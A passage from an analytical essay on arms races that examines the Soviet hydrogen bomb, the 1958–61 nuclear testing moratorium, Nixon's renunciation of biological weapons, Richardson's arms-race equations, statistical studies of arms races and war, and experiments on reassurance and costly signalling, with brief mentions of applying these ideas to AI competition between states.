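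York thought that without the stimulus of the American tests, the Soviet superbomb would more likely have come years later. Goncharov's account of the effect of Bravo supports him. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews went further in a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, arguing that fallout from American tests gave rivals essential information for copying the bomb. But in Goncharov's account, Soviet scientists learned mainly that a better design existed, which was enough to make them look for it. York also believed that the Soviet Union had made the bomb a high priority only in late 1949 or early 1950. The orders of June 1948, which came to light after he wrote, make it less likely that American restraint would have stopped the work. York himself thought the chance that both countries would ultimately have done without the bomb was much less than even.

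Bundy argued that the United States could have tested Soviet intentions at little risk. It could have proposed that neither country explode a thermonuclear device, though both could continue theoretical work. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding it, and each side could detect a large explosion from outside the other's territory. Such a ban would have had to come before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, made this point to Acheson in early 1952, but Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop.

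Bundy thought that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but objected that nobody had offered him a third. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a mutual limit. A Soviet refusal would have done the United States almost no harm. If Stalin had accepted and then tested a bomb, that would have been strong evidence of bad faith. If he had accepted and not tested, that would have been some evidence that Soviet leaders could live with a limit. Because Washington never asked, the hydrogen bomb case cannot show that Stalin exploited restraint. However, the archives show that he would probably have kept building the bomb, at least for a time, whatever Truman decided.

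American scientists kept arguing about how the Soviet Union would respond. In a secret assessment of May 1952, which Gorelik reproduces, the physicist Hans Bethe warned that publicly intensifying the American effort would force the Russians to try harder. Teller replied that August that the Russians might already be ahead. Bethe was right that American tests would spur the Soviet programme, but wrong to hope that Soviet scientists would waste years on the obsolete design Fuchs had given them. They pursued that design until the end of 1953 while also developing a different one.

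### The testing moratorium of 1958–1961

The hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s spread fallout around the world and strengthened the movements against nuclear weapons. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put President Eisenhower under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, because it had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to start one. It resumed testing that autumn while the Americans and British completed their tests.

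Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing from 31 October 1958, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no known tests for nearly three years after that. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume after giving notice. France, which had never joined, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and tested three more over the next fourteen months.

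On 31 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. At the end of October, the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever tested. The countries that had observed the moratorium, together with France, carried out more than 250 tests in the 16 months after the Soviet announcement, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*.

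The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing to test while the moratorium was in force. American intelligence analysts concluded within days that work at the test sites had been going on "for many months", in an estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They believed that Soviet officers and scientists had been pressing increasingly to test missile defences and new warheads. They also could not rule out secret Soviet tests during the moratorium. The preparations gave the Soviet Union a real advantage, since it could start atmospheric tests at once, while the United States took until April 1962 to begin a comparable series.

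Preparation alone does not show that Khrushchev had decided to cheat. The analysts called the work "contingent", meaning it kept open the option to test. Kennedy was also considering whether to resume testing when the Soviet announcement came. The United States must have kept a similar option open, because it tested underground within about two weeks. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders probably expected the Americans to go first and take the blame, and had to decide for themselves when that did not happen.

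The analysts thought Khrushchev made the decision because of Berlin. He was demanding that the Western powers accept a change in West Berlin's status, and they were refusing and strengthening their forces. Earlier Soviet military displays had not changed their position, and a huge bomb was a more frightening display. This fits the deterrence model poorly, because Western firmness rather than restraint seems to have prompted the decision. It doesn't fit the spiral model well either, if Khrushchev was mainly trying to intimidate.

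How much the Berlin crisis explains the decision to resume testing depends partly on when Khrushchev made it. The analysts put it in late July, when Kennedy announced a large military build-up. But Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. If he was right, the build-up came too late to cause the decision, but Berlin could still have influenced it, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had clashed over the city at their Vienna meeting in June. Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans and endanger the talks. Khrushchev publicly rebuked him for meddling in politics and insisted on dealing with the West from a position of strength.

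French testing is a weaker explanation. Moscow complained about it in the announcement, with some reason, because an ally of the United States was free to test while the Soviet Union was not. But Moscow had waited more than eighteen months after the first French explosion, and France's early bombs were far less powerful than the hydrogen bombs both superpowers already had. The French tests gave Soviet leaders a justification to use when they wanted one, and perhaps added to the case for preparing the sites.

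The talks in Geneva had stalled over how to check for underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. The West wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union refused, partly because they might discover it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023). The refusal looked like evidence of cheating, although a government hiding weakness would have refused too. Khrushchev had such a weakness to hide, since he had been bluffing about his missiles, and American satellites were exposing the bluff that same summer.

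Public opinion did little to hold Khrushchev to the pause. Time reported protests from Danish workers, Japanese peace campaigners and a Nigerian trade union leader who recalled Soviet support for the campaign against the French tests. But Khrushchev announced that he would resume testing two days before a conference of non-aligned leaders in Belgrade. The American analysts thought he expected frightened governments to press the West for concessions. In Patell and Guest's terms, he had tied his hands with a public promise, but the penalty for breaking it was too small to make him keep it.

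Weapons establishments had their own reasons to end the moratorium on nuclear tests. According to Project Syndicate's article, they pressed for new tests throughout it, but this was less true in Britain. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds great reluctance there to resume testing, and no strong lobbying by the armed forces or atomic scientists. Britain still agreed to join the Americans in a new series, so a rival looking only at its tests could easily have overestimated how much it wanted them.

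There is some evidence that the Soviet Union exploited the pause, since its officials used the time to prepare a test series that the Americans could not quickly match. But it also left its test sites idle for almost three years, which is hard to explain if it saw the pause only as an opportunity. Disbelief may also have contributed, if the analysts were right that Soviet leaders expected the Americans to resume testing. In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how to check for them.

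### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Of the three cases, this comes closest to what the deterrence model requires, because the United States stopped a large programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The two countries and Britain then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

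The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to create a second generation of weapons to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet scientists later developed anthrax that resisted several drugs and microbes that could evade detection. The weapons were meant to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear attack in an all-out war, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

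Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. They knew that the Americans had ordered the destruction of their stocks and that many researchers had lost their jobs, but they assumed that the work was continuing under heavier secrecy. His account suggests that this is a less clear case of exploitation than it first appears.

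Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA, was one of several channels through which the United States fed Moscow false reports of a hidden American biological weapons programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the Americans were being "a little too clever". Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, and that this belief helped drive the Soviet programme.

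A planted report could sway even officials who reasoned well. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they saw a 50% chance that the Americans had kept a secret programme, and then an agent reported one. Suppose also that they expected the agent to make such a report with probability 0.8 if the programme existed and 0.1 if it did not. By Bayes' rule, their estimate that it existed would rise to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.89. Nixon's speech would do little to lower it, because a government with a secret programme would have made the same speech.

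Moscow had other reasons for doubt. The United States continued defensive research, which uses many of the same microbes and much of the same equipment as weapons work. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of poisons that Nixon had ordered destroyed. This came too late to explain the original Soviet decision, but it could have helped confirm suspicions. The renunciation was also fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions. American officials thought biological weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so even a greedy state might have given them up.

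How much the disbelief mattered is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records. The scientists may have sincerely believed in a hidden American programme because their superiors told them it existed, even if those superiors knew better or did not care. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents from the last years of the Cold War in which top Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the Soviet programme after American and British protests. The documents show that these leaders knew by then what they had to hide, but do not show why their predecessors had approved the work twenty years earlier.

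The Soviet programme also had domestic causes. British intelligence was filing reports on Russian germ warfare as early as 1924, and the Soviet military already had laboratories and staff when Nixon spoke. Alibek and Handelman credit much of the later expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind after decades of political interference, and weapons work was a way to get money and equipment for it. Ovchinnikov could have made much the same case, and perhaps a stronger one, if the American programme had continued.

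Soviet leaders did not act as though they saw American weakness and wanted to press their advantage. They built the weapon in secret, so they could not use it to extract concessions, and there is no sign that they made bolder demands because Nixon had disarmed. They may still have exploited his renunciation in a narrower sense, by acquiring a weapon for wartime that they thought the United States lacked. Showing this would require papers from 1969 to 1971 in which senior Soviet officials accepted that the American programme was over and gave this as a reason to expand their own.

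### A pause that nobody can check

In the earlier worked example, a pause lowered the estimated chance that a rival was greedy from 0.30 to 0.10, but only because officials could see that the rival had paused. If they can see only an announcement, and a greedy state would make the same announcement, the estimate stays at 0.30. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was genuine, and the United States gave up whatever military advantage they offered, but the decision provided little of the reassurance that inspections might have.

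The Americans could not check the Soviet side either. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American officials suspected a violation of the convention, but the matter stayed in dispute until after the Soviet collapse. For most of two decades, they could not tell whether their restraint had led to Soviet restraint or to a Soviet build-up, so they could not use Soviet actions as evidence for or against either model.

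A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have been far easier to check in 1950. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test from fallout, and Beria knew about the Mike test within a month. Each side could still have done theoretical work under such a ban, but both governments would have learned within a few years whether the other was willing to stop short of a working weapon.

Even direct inspection may not persuade a government that has reasons to disbelieve the findings. Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that visited former American biological weapons sites in December 1991. He found disused buildings and civilian research, and concluded that the American programme had ended. His superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans of continuing it.

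## Statistical tests of action and reaction in arms races

Historians tend to write about cases in which a state responded to a rival's leap or ignored a rival's pause. Statistical studies can also include quiet years and rivalries in which little happened. Researchers have used these studies to test whether one state's arming follows another's and whether arms races lead to war.

### Richardson's equations

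The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960, seven years after his death. The model describes how the arms of two states, *x* and *y*, change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

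The first term is the reaction to the rival, so a state with a high *k* builds quickly when the other side is well armed. The second is the burden of the state's own arms, which slows further building. The third is a fixed grievance, which is positive for a dissatisfied state and negative for a contented one. The arms levels settle if *αβ* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the burdens outweigh the reactions. If *kl* is greater, they move further and further from equilibrium.

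If two identical states each start with 20 units of arms, a burden coefficient of 0.4, a grievance of 10 and a reaction coefficient of 0.2, each adds (0.2 × 20) − (0.4 × 20) + 10, or 6 units, in the first year. Growth then slows, and both states approach 50 units. If the reaction coefficient is 0.5 instead, each year's increase is larger than the last.

| Arms of each state after | Reaction coefficient 0.2 | Reaction coefficient 0.5 |
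|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20 | 20 |
| 1 year | 26 | 32 |
| 2 years | 31 | 45 |
| 5 years | 40 | 93 |
| 10 years | 47 | 211 |

Even contented states can enter an arms race. If the coefficient stays at 0.5 but each grievance is changed to −1, neither state would arm if left alone. They disarm if both start with 5 units, but if both start with 20, fear outweighs contentment and their arms grow without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

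Adding a third state can also destabilize a stable pair. With a burden of 0.4 and a reaction of 0.3 to each rival, any two states would settle at steady arms levels. Three states would not, because each would react to two rivals with a combined coefficient of 0.6, which is greater than the burden.

In these equations, the spiral model implies a positive *k*. The deterrence model implies a negative *k*, at least when the other side cuts its forces, and domestic momentum implies a *k* close to zero. But a positive *k* does not prove that a state is acting out of fear, because a state planning a conquest must also add forces when its intended victim does.

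### Fitting the equations to data

Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and added his two equations together, which gives

growth in total spending = (*k* − *α*) × total spending + a constant

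When Richardson plotted growth against total spending, his four points lay almost on a straight line with a slope of about 0.73. He took this to mean that *k* exceeded *α* by that amount and that the race was a runaway.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, partly because there are only four points. The line would also be exactly the same if neither alliance reacted to the other (*k* = 0) and each alliance's own spending drove further increases (*α* = −0.73). Adding the alliances together also hides who moved first. Between 1909 and 1911, French and Russian spending rose from £115 million to £128 million while Germany's fell slightly, and then Germany's jumped by more than half in two years. The data exclude Britain, so they provide little evidence about the dreadnought race.

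Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that this problem runs through the later research. Steady growth on both sides may come from mutual reaction, from arms industries in each country, or from a shared fear of a third state. The coefficients are also hard to interpret, since *α* might measure exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state approaches a level of arms it had already chosen. Researchers must choose an exchange rate, a time lag and which other influences to include, and those who try enough combinations may find the result they expected. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence that such equations reliably describe military spending over time. This weakens the case for a simple spiral but doesn't support the deterrence model, because few of these studies test whether a state arms faster when its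 rival stops.

### Did the Americans overreact?

In September 1967, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara told newspaper editors that a nuclear build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended. He said this action–reaction phenomenon fuelled the arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) points out that he used the same speech to endorse a limited missile defence. He also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, by which a weapon that works creates pressure to buy far more of it than prudence requires. This was a second explanation for the build-up, and it does not depend on a rival's actions.

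In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara also described how the United States planned its forces, saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Five years earlier, he had privately advised Kennedy to double the estimated requirement. Such planning can produce a larger force than the threat requires, even when the intelligence is accurate.

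Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action–reaction account in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He reasoned that if the Americans habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then overreacted, their forecasts should have been too high. He compared forecasts that defense secretaries had published during the 1960s with the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the forecast range exceeded the true figure in none of the 51 forecasts, the middle in two, and the high end in nine.

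An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the record of the previous twenty years showed the reverse, and that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the official worst case. The disagreement is partly about dates, since forecasts made during the missile gap were far too high, while those Wohlstetter studied were mostly too low. It also matters whether analysts are counting missiles or judging their quality. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the 1970s, when many Americans feared that a first strike could destroy US missiles in their silos.

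Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence against the idea that inflated forecasts drove American building in the 1960s, but much weaker evidence against action and reaction in general, because they cover only the American side. American forecasters might even have underestimated Soviet building because they did not foresee how strongly the Soviet Union would respond to the American build-up of the early 1960s.

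Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, extend Wohlstetter's case to later decades. They found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint, and argue that American restraint sometimes encouraged a Soviet build-up. Richard Perle, for example, told them that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design against. They also give cases in which American build-ups seem to have reduced a rival's effort. American air defences, for instance, may have led the Soviet Union to put less emphasis on bombers.

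Much of this evidence comes from interviews with former American officials, several of whom had promoted the weapons in dispute. The researchers reject only the narrow claim that the United States led the race and its rivals followed, and they accept that the two sides influenced each other. An official American history of the competition up to 1972, which they quote, goes further, concluding that no sweeping generalisation about action–reaction cycles, "inexorable Soviet designs" or technological momentum could survive a close look at the events.

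### "When we cut, they build"

In an often-quoted argument against restraint, Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, told a congressional committee in 1979 that Soviet spending did not respond to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." In Richardson's terms, Brown was saying that the Soviet reaction coefficient, *k*, was zero. That fits an explanation based on domestic momentum at least as well as it fits the deterrence model.

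According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, American defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, before Brown spoke. But much of that fall came from the end of the Vietnam War, so Soviet planners had little reason to treat it as a gesture towards them.

After Brown made his comparison, American intelligence agencies concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed in the mid-1970s. They first dated the slowdown to 1976 and then, in a 1986 report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, to 1974. The report estimated that Soviet spending had risen by nearly half between 1965 and 1975, or about 4 per cent a year. The newspaper put the later rate at 2 per cent. By these estimates, Soviet growth was already slowing when Brown said that it showed no response.

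The revision weakens his claim but does not establish the opposite. Soviet spending was already high and still rising. The CIA complained that accounts of the slowdown were too narrow, because Soviet defence activities in 1981 would have cost about 45 per cent more than American ones in dollars. That method prices Soviet conscripts at American wages, which makes a conscript army look expensive. The 1986 report gave no reason for the slowdown, and a weakening economy could explain it as well as American restraint.

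The United States rearmed quickly in the early 1980s, but the CIA estimated that Soviet weapons purchases kept growing at only about 1 per cent a year through 1984, which suggests that the Soviet Union didn't respond to American building either. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which counted only about 350 major weapons systems, put the growth at 3 to 4 per cent. Any estimate of the Soviet reaction therefore depends on which agency's figures a researcher uses.

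### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson noticed that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. That count leaves out races that ended peacefully, so later researchers started from disputes and asked which became wars.

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He measured how fast each side's military spending was growing before each dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high product as an arms race. Disputes that followed a race nearly always ended in war, and the rest almost never did.

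Critics found two main faults in Wallace's method. He multiplied the two states' growth rates, so one state's very rapid build-up could count as a race even if the other had hardly responded. He also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so a few large wars supplied most of his cases. Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983, merging disputes that belonged to the same war and counting a race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years.

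| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

In Diehl's version, ten of the thirteen wars began without an arms race. Disputes that followed a race were still somewhat more likely to end in war, but one fewer such war would have lowered their rate to 17 per cent, close to the rate for other disputes.

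Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by comparing the rival measures on great-power disputes over a longer period. She found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, though by less than Wallace had claimed. Later work suggested that nuclear weapons might weaken the link.

All these studies began with a dispute, so they could not show whether arms races cause disputes. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead studied pairs of states that regarded each other as strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. They identified races by three-year periods in which both states rapidly increased military spending or personnel, whether or not a dispute followed. Races made both disputes and wars more likely. In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued that long-running rivalry accounts for much of this pattern, since rivals are more likely both to arm and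 to fight. They found some sign that arms races have a separate effect late in a rivalry.

Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does. Settling that question would not favour either model, because two frightened states that arm against each other and a greedy state whose victim arms too late both appear in the data as a mutual build-up followed by a war. Causation can also run in reverse, since a state that expects an attack next year will buy weapons this year.

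A better test would examine how a rival responded to military cuts that a state made for unrelated reasons, such as a banking crisis or a change in tax revenue. The rival would have to notice the cut and understand that it affected the forces the rival feared. As the American cuts after Vietnam show, a fall in the total budget often fails the second condition.

### What spending data miss about a leap

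Spending data can miss a state's reaction to a technological leap, because the leap changes what the state gets for its money. If a government with a budget of 100 moves 5 from bombers to missiles after a rival's breakthrough, its total spending doesn't change and the statistics show no reaction. Counting missiles also hides the change when a government fits several warheads to a missile that used to carry one. Cheap responses, such as the decoys and faster-burning rockets that Soviet engineers proposed against Star Wars, are especially easy to miss. Long lead times also make the timing of reactions hard to establish, since a weapon that enters service this year may be a response to something the rival did a decade ago, or to nothing the rival did at all.

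A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment suggests that these omissions matter. According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, it concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the size of its build-up owed more to its arms industry's need for steady production. A statistician who studied only the size of the build-up would have found the influence of the arms industry and missed the reaction to American technology.

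Richardson's equations also assume constant coefficients, but a technological leap may change how strongly each side reacts. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 provided some of the better evidence for a stable action–reaction pattern. According to Smith, the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries went nuclear.

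## Experiments on how people judge a rival's moves

Experiments give more direct evidence than spending figures of how people interpret a rival's moves, because spending figures record only what governments bought. The experiments test whether people reason as the spiral and deterrence models describe. Researchers randomly assign participants to read about different moves, so they can be fairly sure what caused any difference in the answers. Experiments cannot show how a real rival would have responded to a build-up or a pause. They also leave out the laboratories and contractors that may keep a programme going whatever anyone believes.

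### Taking the other side's view

The spiral model assumes that people fail to see how threatening their own country's defensive moves look to other countries. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this assumption in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, using parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found evidence of this failure in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese.

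The researchers also tested the remedy that Herz favoured by prompting some participants to put themselves in the other side's place. This changed the policies they preferred, but it often made them more willing to escalate. Whether it did depended on what they already believed about the adversary. Someone who thinks a rival is hostile will tend to imagine hostile intentions and find new reasons to be firm.

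The exercise did not necessarily mislead them. If a rival is greedy, an accurate view of its motives should make a state firmer, as the deterrence model recommends. To know whether people had understood the rival better or worse, a researcher would need to compare their guesses with its actual motives.

*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) compared people's guesses about why others were worried with the worried people's own explanations, although it studied Americans and not rival states. Half of the 839 participants rated how far nine possible harms, from bodily injury to financial loss, explained their own worries about climate change or illegal immigration. The other half guessed what ratings worried people would give. Landau-Wells treated the worried people's answers as a cloud of points and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside the cloud.

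Guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did well. Sharing that belief doubled or tripled the odds of an accurate guess, even after controlling for party and ideology. Guessers who didn't share it did no better than random answers, and often worse. But their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, so they had evidently tried. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference.

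These participants were guessing about fellow citizens who had no reason to deceive them. An American official trying to work out why Beijing fears a new American capability has a harder task. If the result carries over to states, officials who think the capability is harmless are the least likely to succeed, and they probably include many of those who funded it.

In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023 to test whether reminding people of things that ought to calm them would reduce their sense of threat. Some respondents were asked to consider whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, and others the economic ties between the countries, nuclear weapons, or the way each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts reduced the sense of threat much. But a survey reminder is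 a weak treatment, because it cannot change what either state can observe about the other's weapons.

A few experiments are more encouraging. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Americans took the perspective of the leader of India or China before saying whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. Many people's answers hardly changed, but support rose sharply among independents and moderate Republicans. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reports that taking the other side's perspective made people less keen to escalate, though mostly not by changing how they thought about the security dilemma. The subject may explain part of the difference, since a climate treaty offers both countries something and threatens national pride less than a military move does.

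*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review for the US Army War College, concludes that perspective taking can make security-dilemma thinking worse when people already feel threatened. Abbe also reports that East Asian observers generally consider more of the circumstances behind a person's behaviour, whereas Americans tend to attribute it to character. Chinese observers still see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, even though considering circumstances might be expected to make them more charitable towards a frightened rival. American views may also be growing more negative. Abbe advises collecting information about how the rival sees things and using it to test assumptions, instead of relying on imagination.

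### Proving peaceful intentions in a laboratory

If observers cannot work out a state's motives by imagining them, the state could try to demonstrate its motives with a moderately costly gesture, as Kydd recommends. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) turned Kydd's later model of reassurance into a game played for money at Purdue University.

The 321 players, almost all undergraduates, each played between 24 and 43 times with random partners. A computer assigned each player a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In each of two rounds, both players simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in the second round were as follows.

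| What happened in the second round | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperated | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperated | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only this player cooperated | $0 | $0 |

A hostile player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, a benign player earns an average of *p* dollars by cooperating and 0.67*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*) dollars by defecting, so cooperating is better if *p* is above one half. The first round, which served as the opening gesture, multiplied these payoffs by a number between 0.2 and 2. Each player then guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct answer.

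The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth only a fifth of the second, hostile players often cooperated to lull their partners, and benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When the first round was worth twice the second, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of them. Partners recognised the difference and trusted first-round cooperation more when the stakes were higher, but many benign players would not risk cooperating at those stakes. Pairs of benign players therefore cooperated most in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate.

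Benign players still cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When two thirds of players were benign, a benign player had good reason to cooperate even without a signal, if other benign players did the same. Yet at most 54 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When only a third of players were benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at moderate stakes.

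Some of this caution was a mistake. Kydd showed that suspicion can be rational, but Yoder and Haynes found, based on how people in the experiment actually played, many situations in which a benign player would have earned more by cooperating first. In one, cooperation was worth $0.91 on average and defection $0.65. Benign players defected in 43 per cent of such situations. The defectors were also less reassured by a partner's cooperation, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. Risk aversion may explain some of the defections, but it does not explain the poorer guesses.

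The game supports the spiral model's claim that two harmless parties can end up in needless conflict. It gives weaker support to the model's remedy, reassurance, which worked worst when mistrust was deepest. A technological leap would probably make reassurance even harder, because giving up a lead that might be decisive resembles the highest stakes in the game, at which benign players were least willing to cooperate. The students also knew the exact odds that a partner was hostile, which no government knows about a rival.

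### Words, deeds and promises

Governments often try to reassure each other with statements, which are easier to make than changes in conduct. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) described a hypothetical undemocratic rising power to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to members of the public. They separately varied what the country said about the international order and whether its foreign aid and investment followed the usual norms. Good behaviour generally reduced the sense of threat more than reassuring statements did. When the behaviour was already good, though, such statements could reduce the sense of threat substantially further. Foreign aid is easier to observe than a decision not to train an AI model, so statements may reassure less when outsiders can't check the conduct they describe.

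A state that sends a costly signal may overestimate its effect. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek gave some players a stronger reason to stand firm and let all of them spend money to show resolve. The players with the stronger reason were more likely to spend, but their opponents did not back down as these players had expected. The experiment tested signals of resolve, not restraint, but a government that makes a sacrifice to show restraint could make the same error and then mistake its rival's indifference for hostility.

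Quek also tested the four kinds of costly signal that Patell and Guest later applied to AI. All four could make a signal more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, helped even when they were low. This mildly supports the idea of leaving AI chips in another country's hands, but it does not address Patell and Guest's objection that an aggressive state would incur sunk costs too.

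They also doubted that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint towards an adversary. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Quek finds that leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight lose support for being inconsistent, and also lose the credit they would have had for staying out. But a leader may consider a drop in approval small compared with a decisive advantage.

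### Does strength make people feel safer?

Political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (*International Organization*, 2025) that a state that has just made a leap may feel more threatened. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs. Gut feelings about foreign rivals tend to be suspicious, so Pomeroy expects a sense of national power to increase the sense of threat.

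In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually attack them with it. Some led a country much stronger than the neighbour, and a strike on the nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of success. The rest led a country of similar strength to the neighbour, and a strike had a 10 per cent chance of success. Leaders of the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale and supported attacking more by a similar amount. The effect was larger among people who already thought that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

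A fuller version in May 2024, with 1,434 Americans, added a group who led a much weaker country with only a 5 per cent chance of a successful strike. Compared with that group, participants who led the much stronger country agreed more strongly that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and supported a strike more, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

The greater willingness to attack could reflect simple calculation. A strike with a 90 per cent chance of success would cut a 10 per cent risk of nuclear attack to 1 per cent, whereas one with a 5 per cent chance would cut it only to 9.5 per cent. The rise in perceived threat is harder to explain this way, because everyone was given the same stated risk, but it is small. Pomeroy attributes it to intuition, but one of his measures of intuition is agreement that risky military action now is better than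 possible losses later, and a careful strategist with a 90 per cent chance of success might well agree with that.

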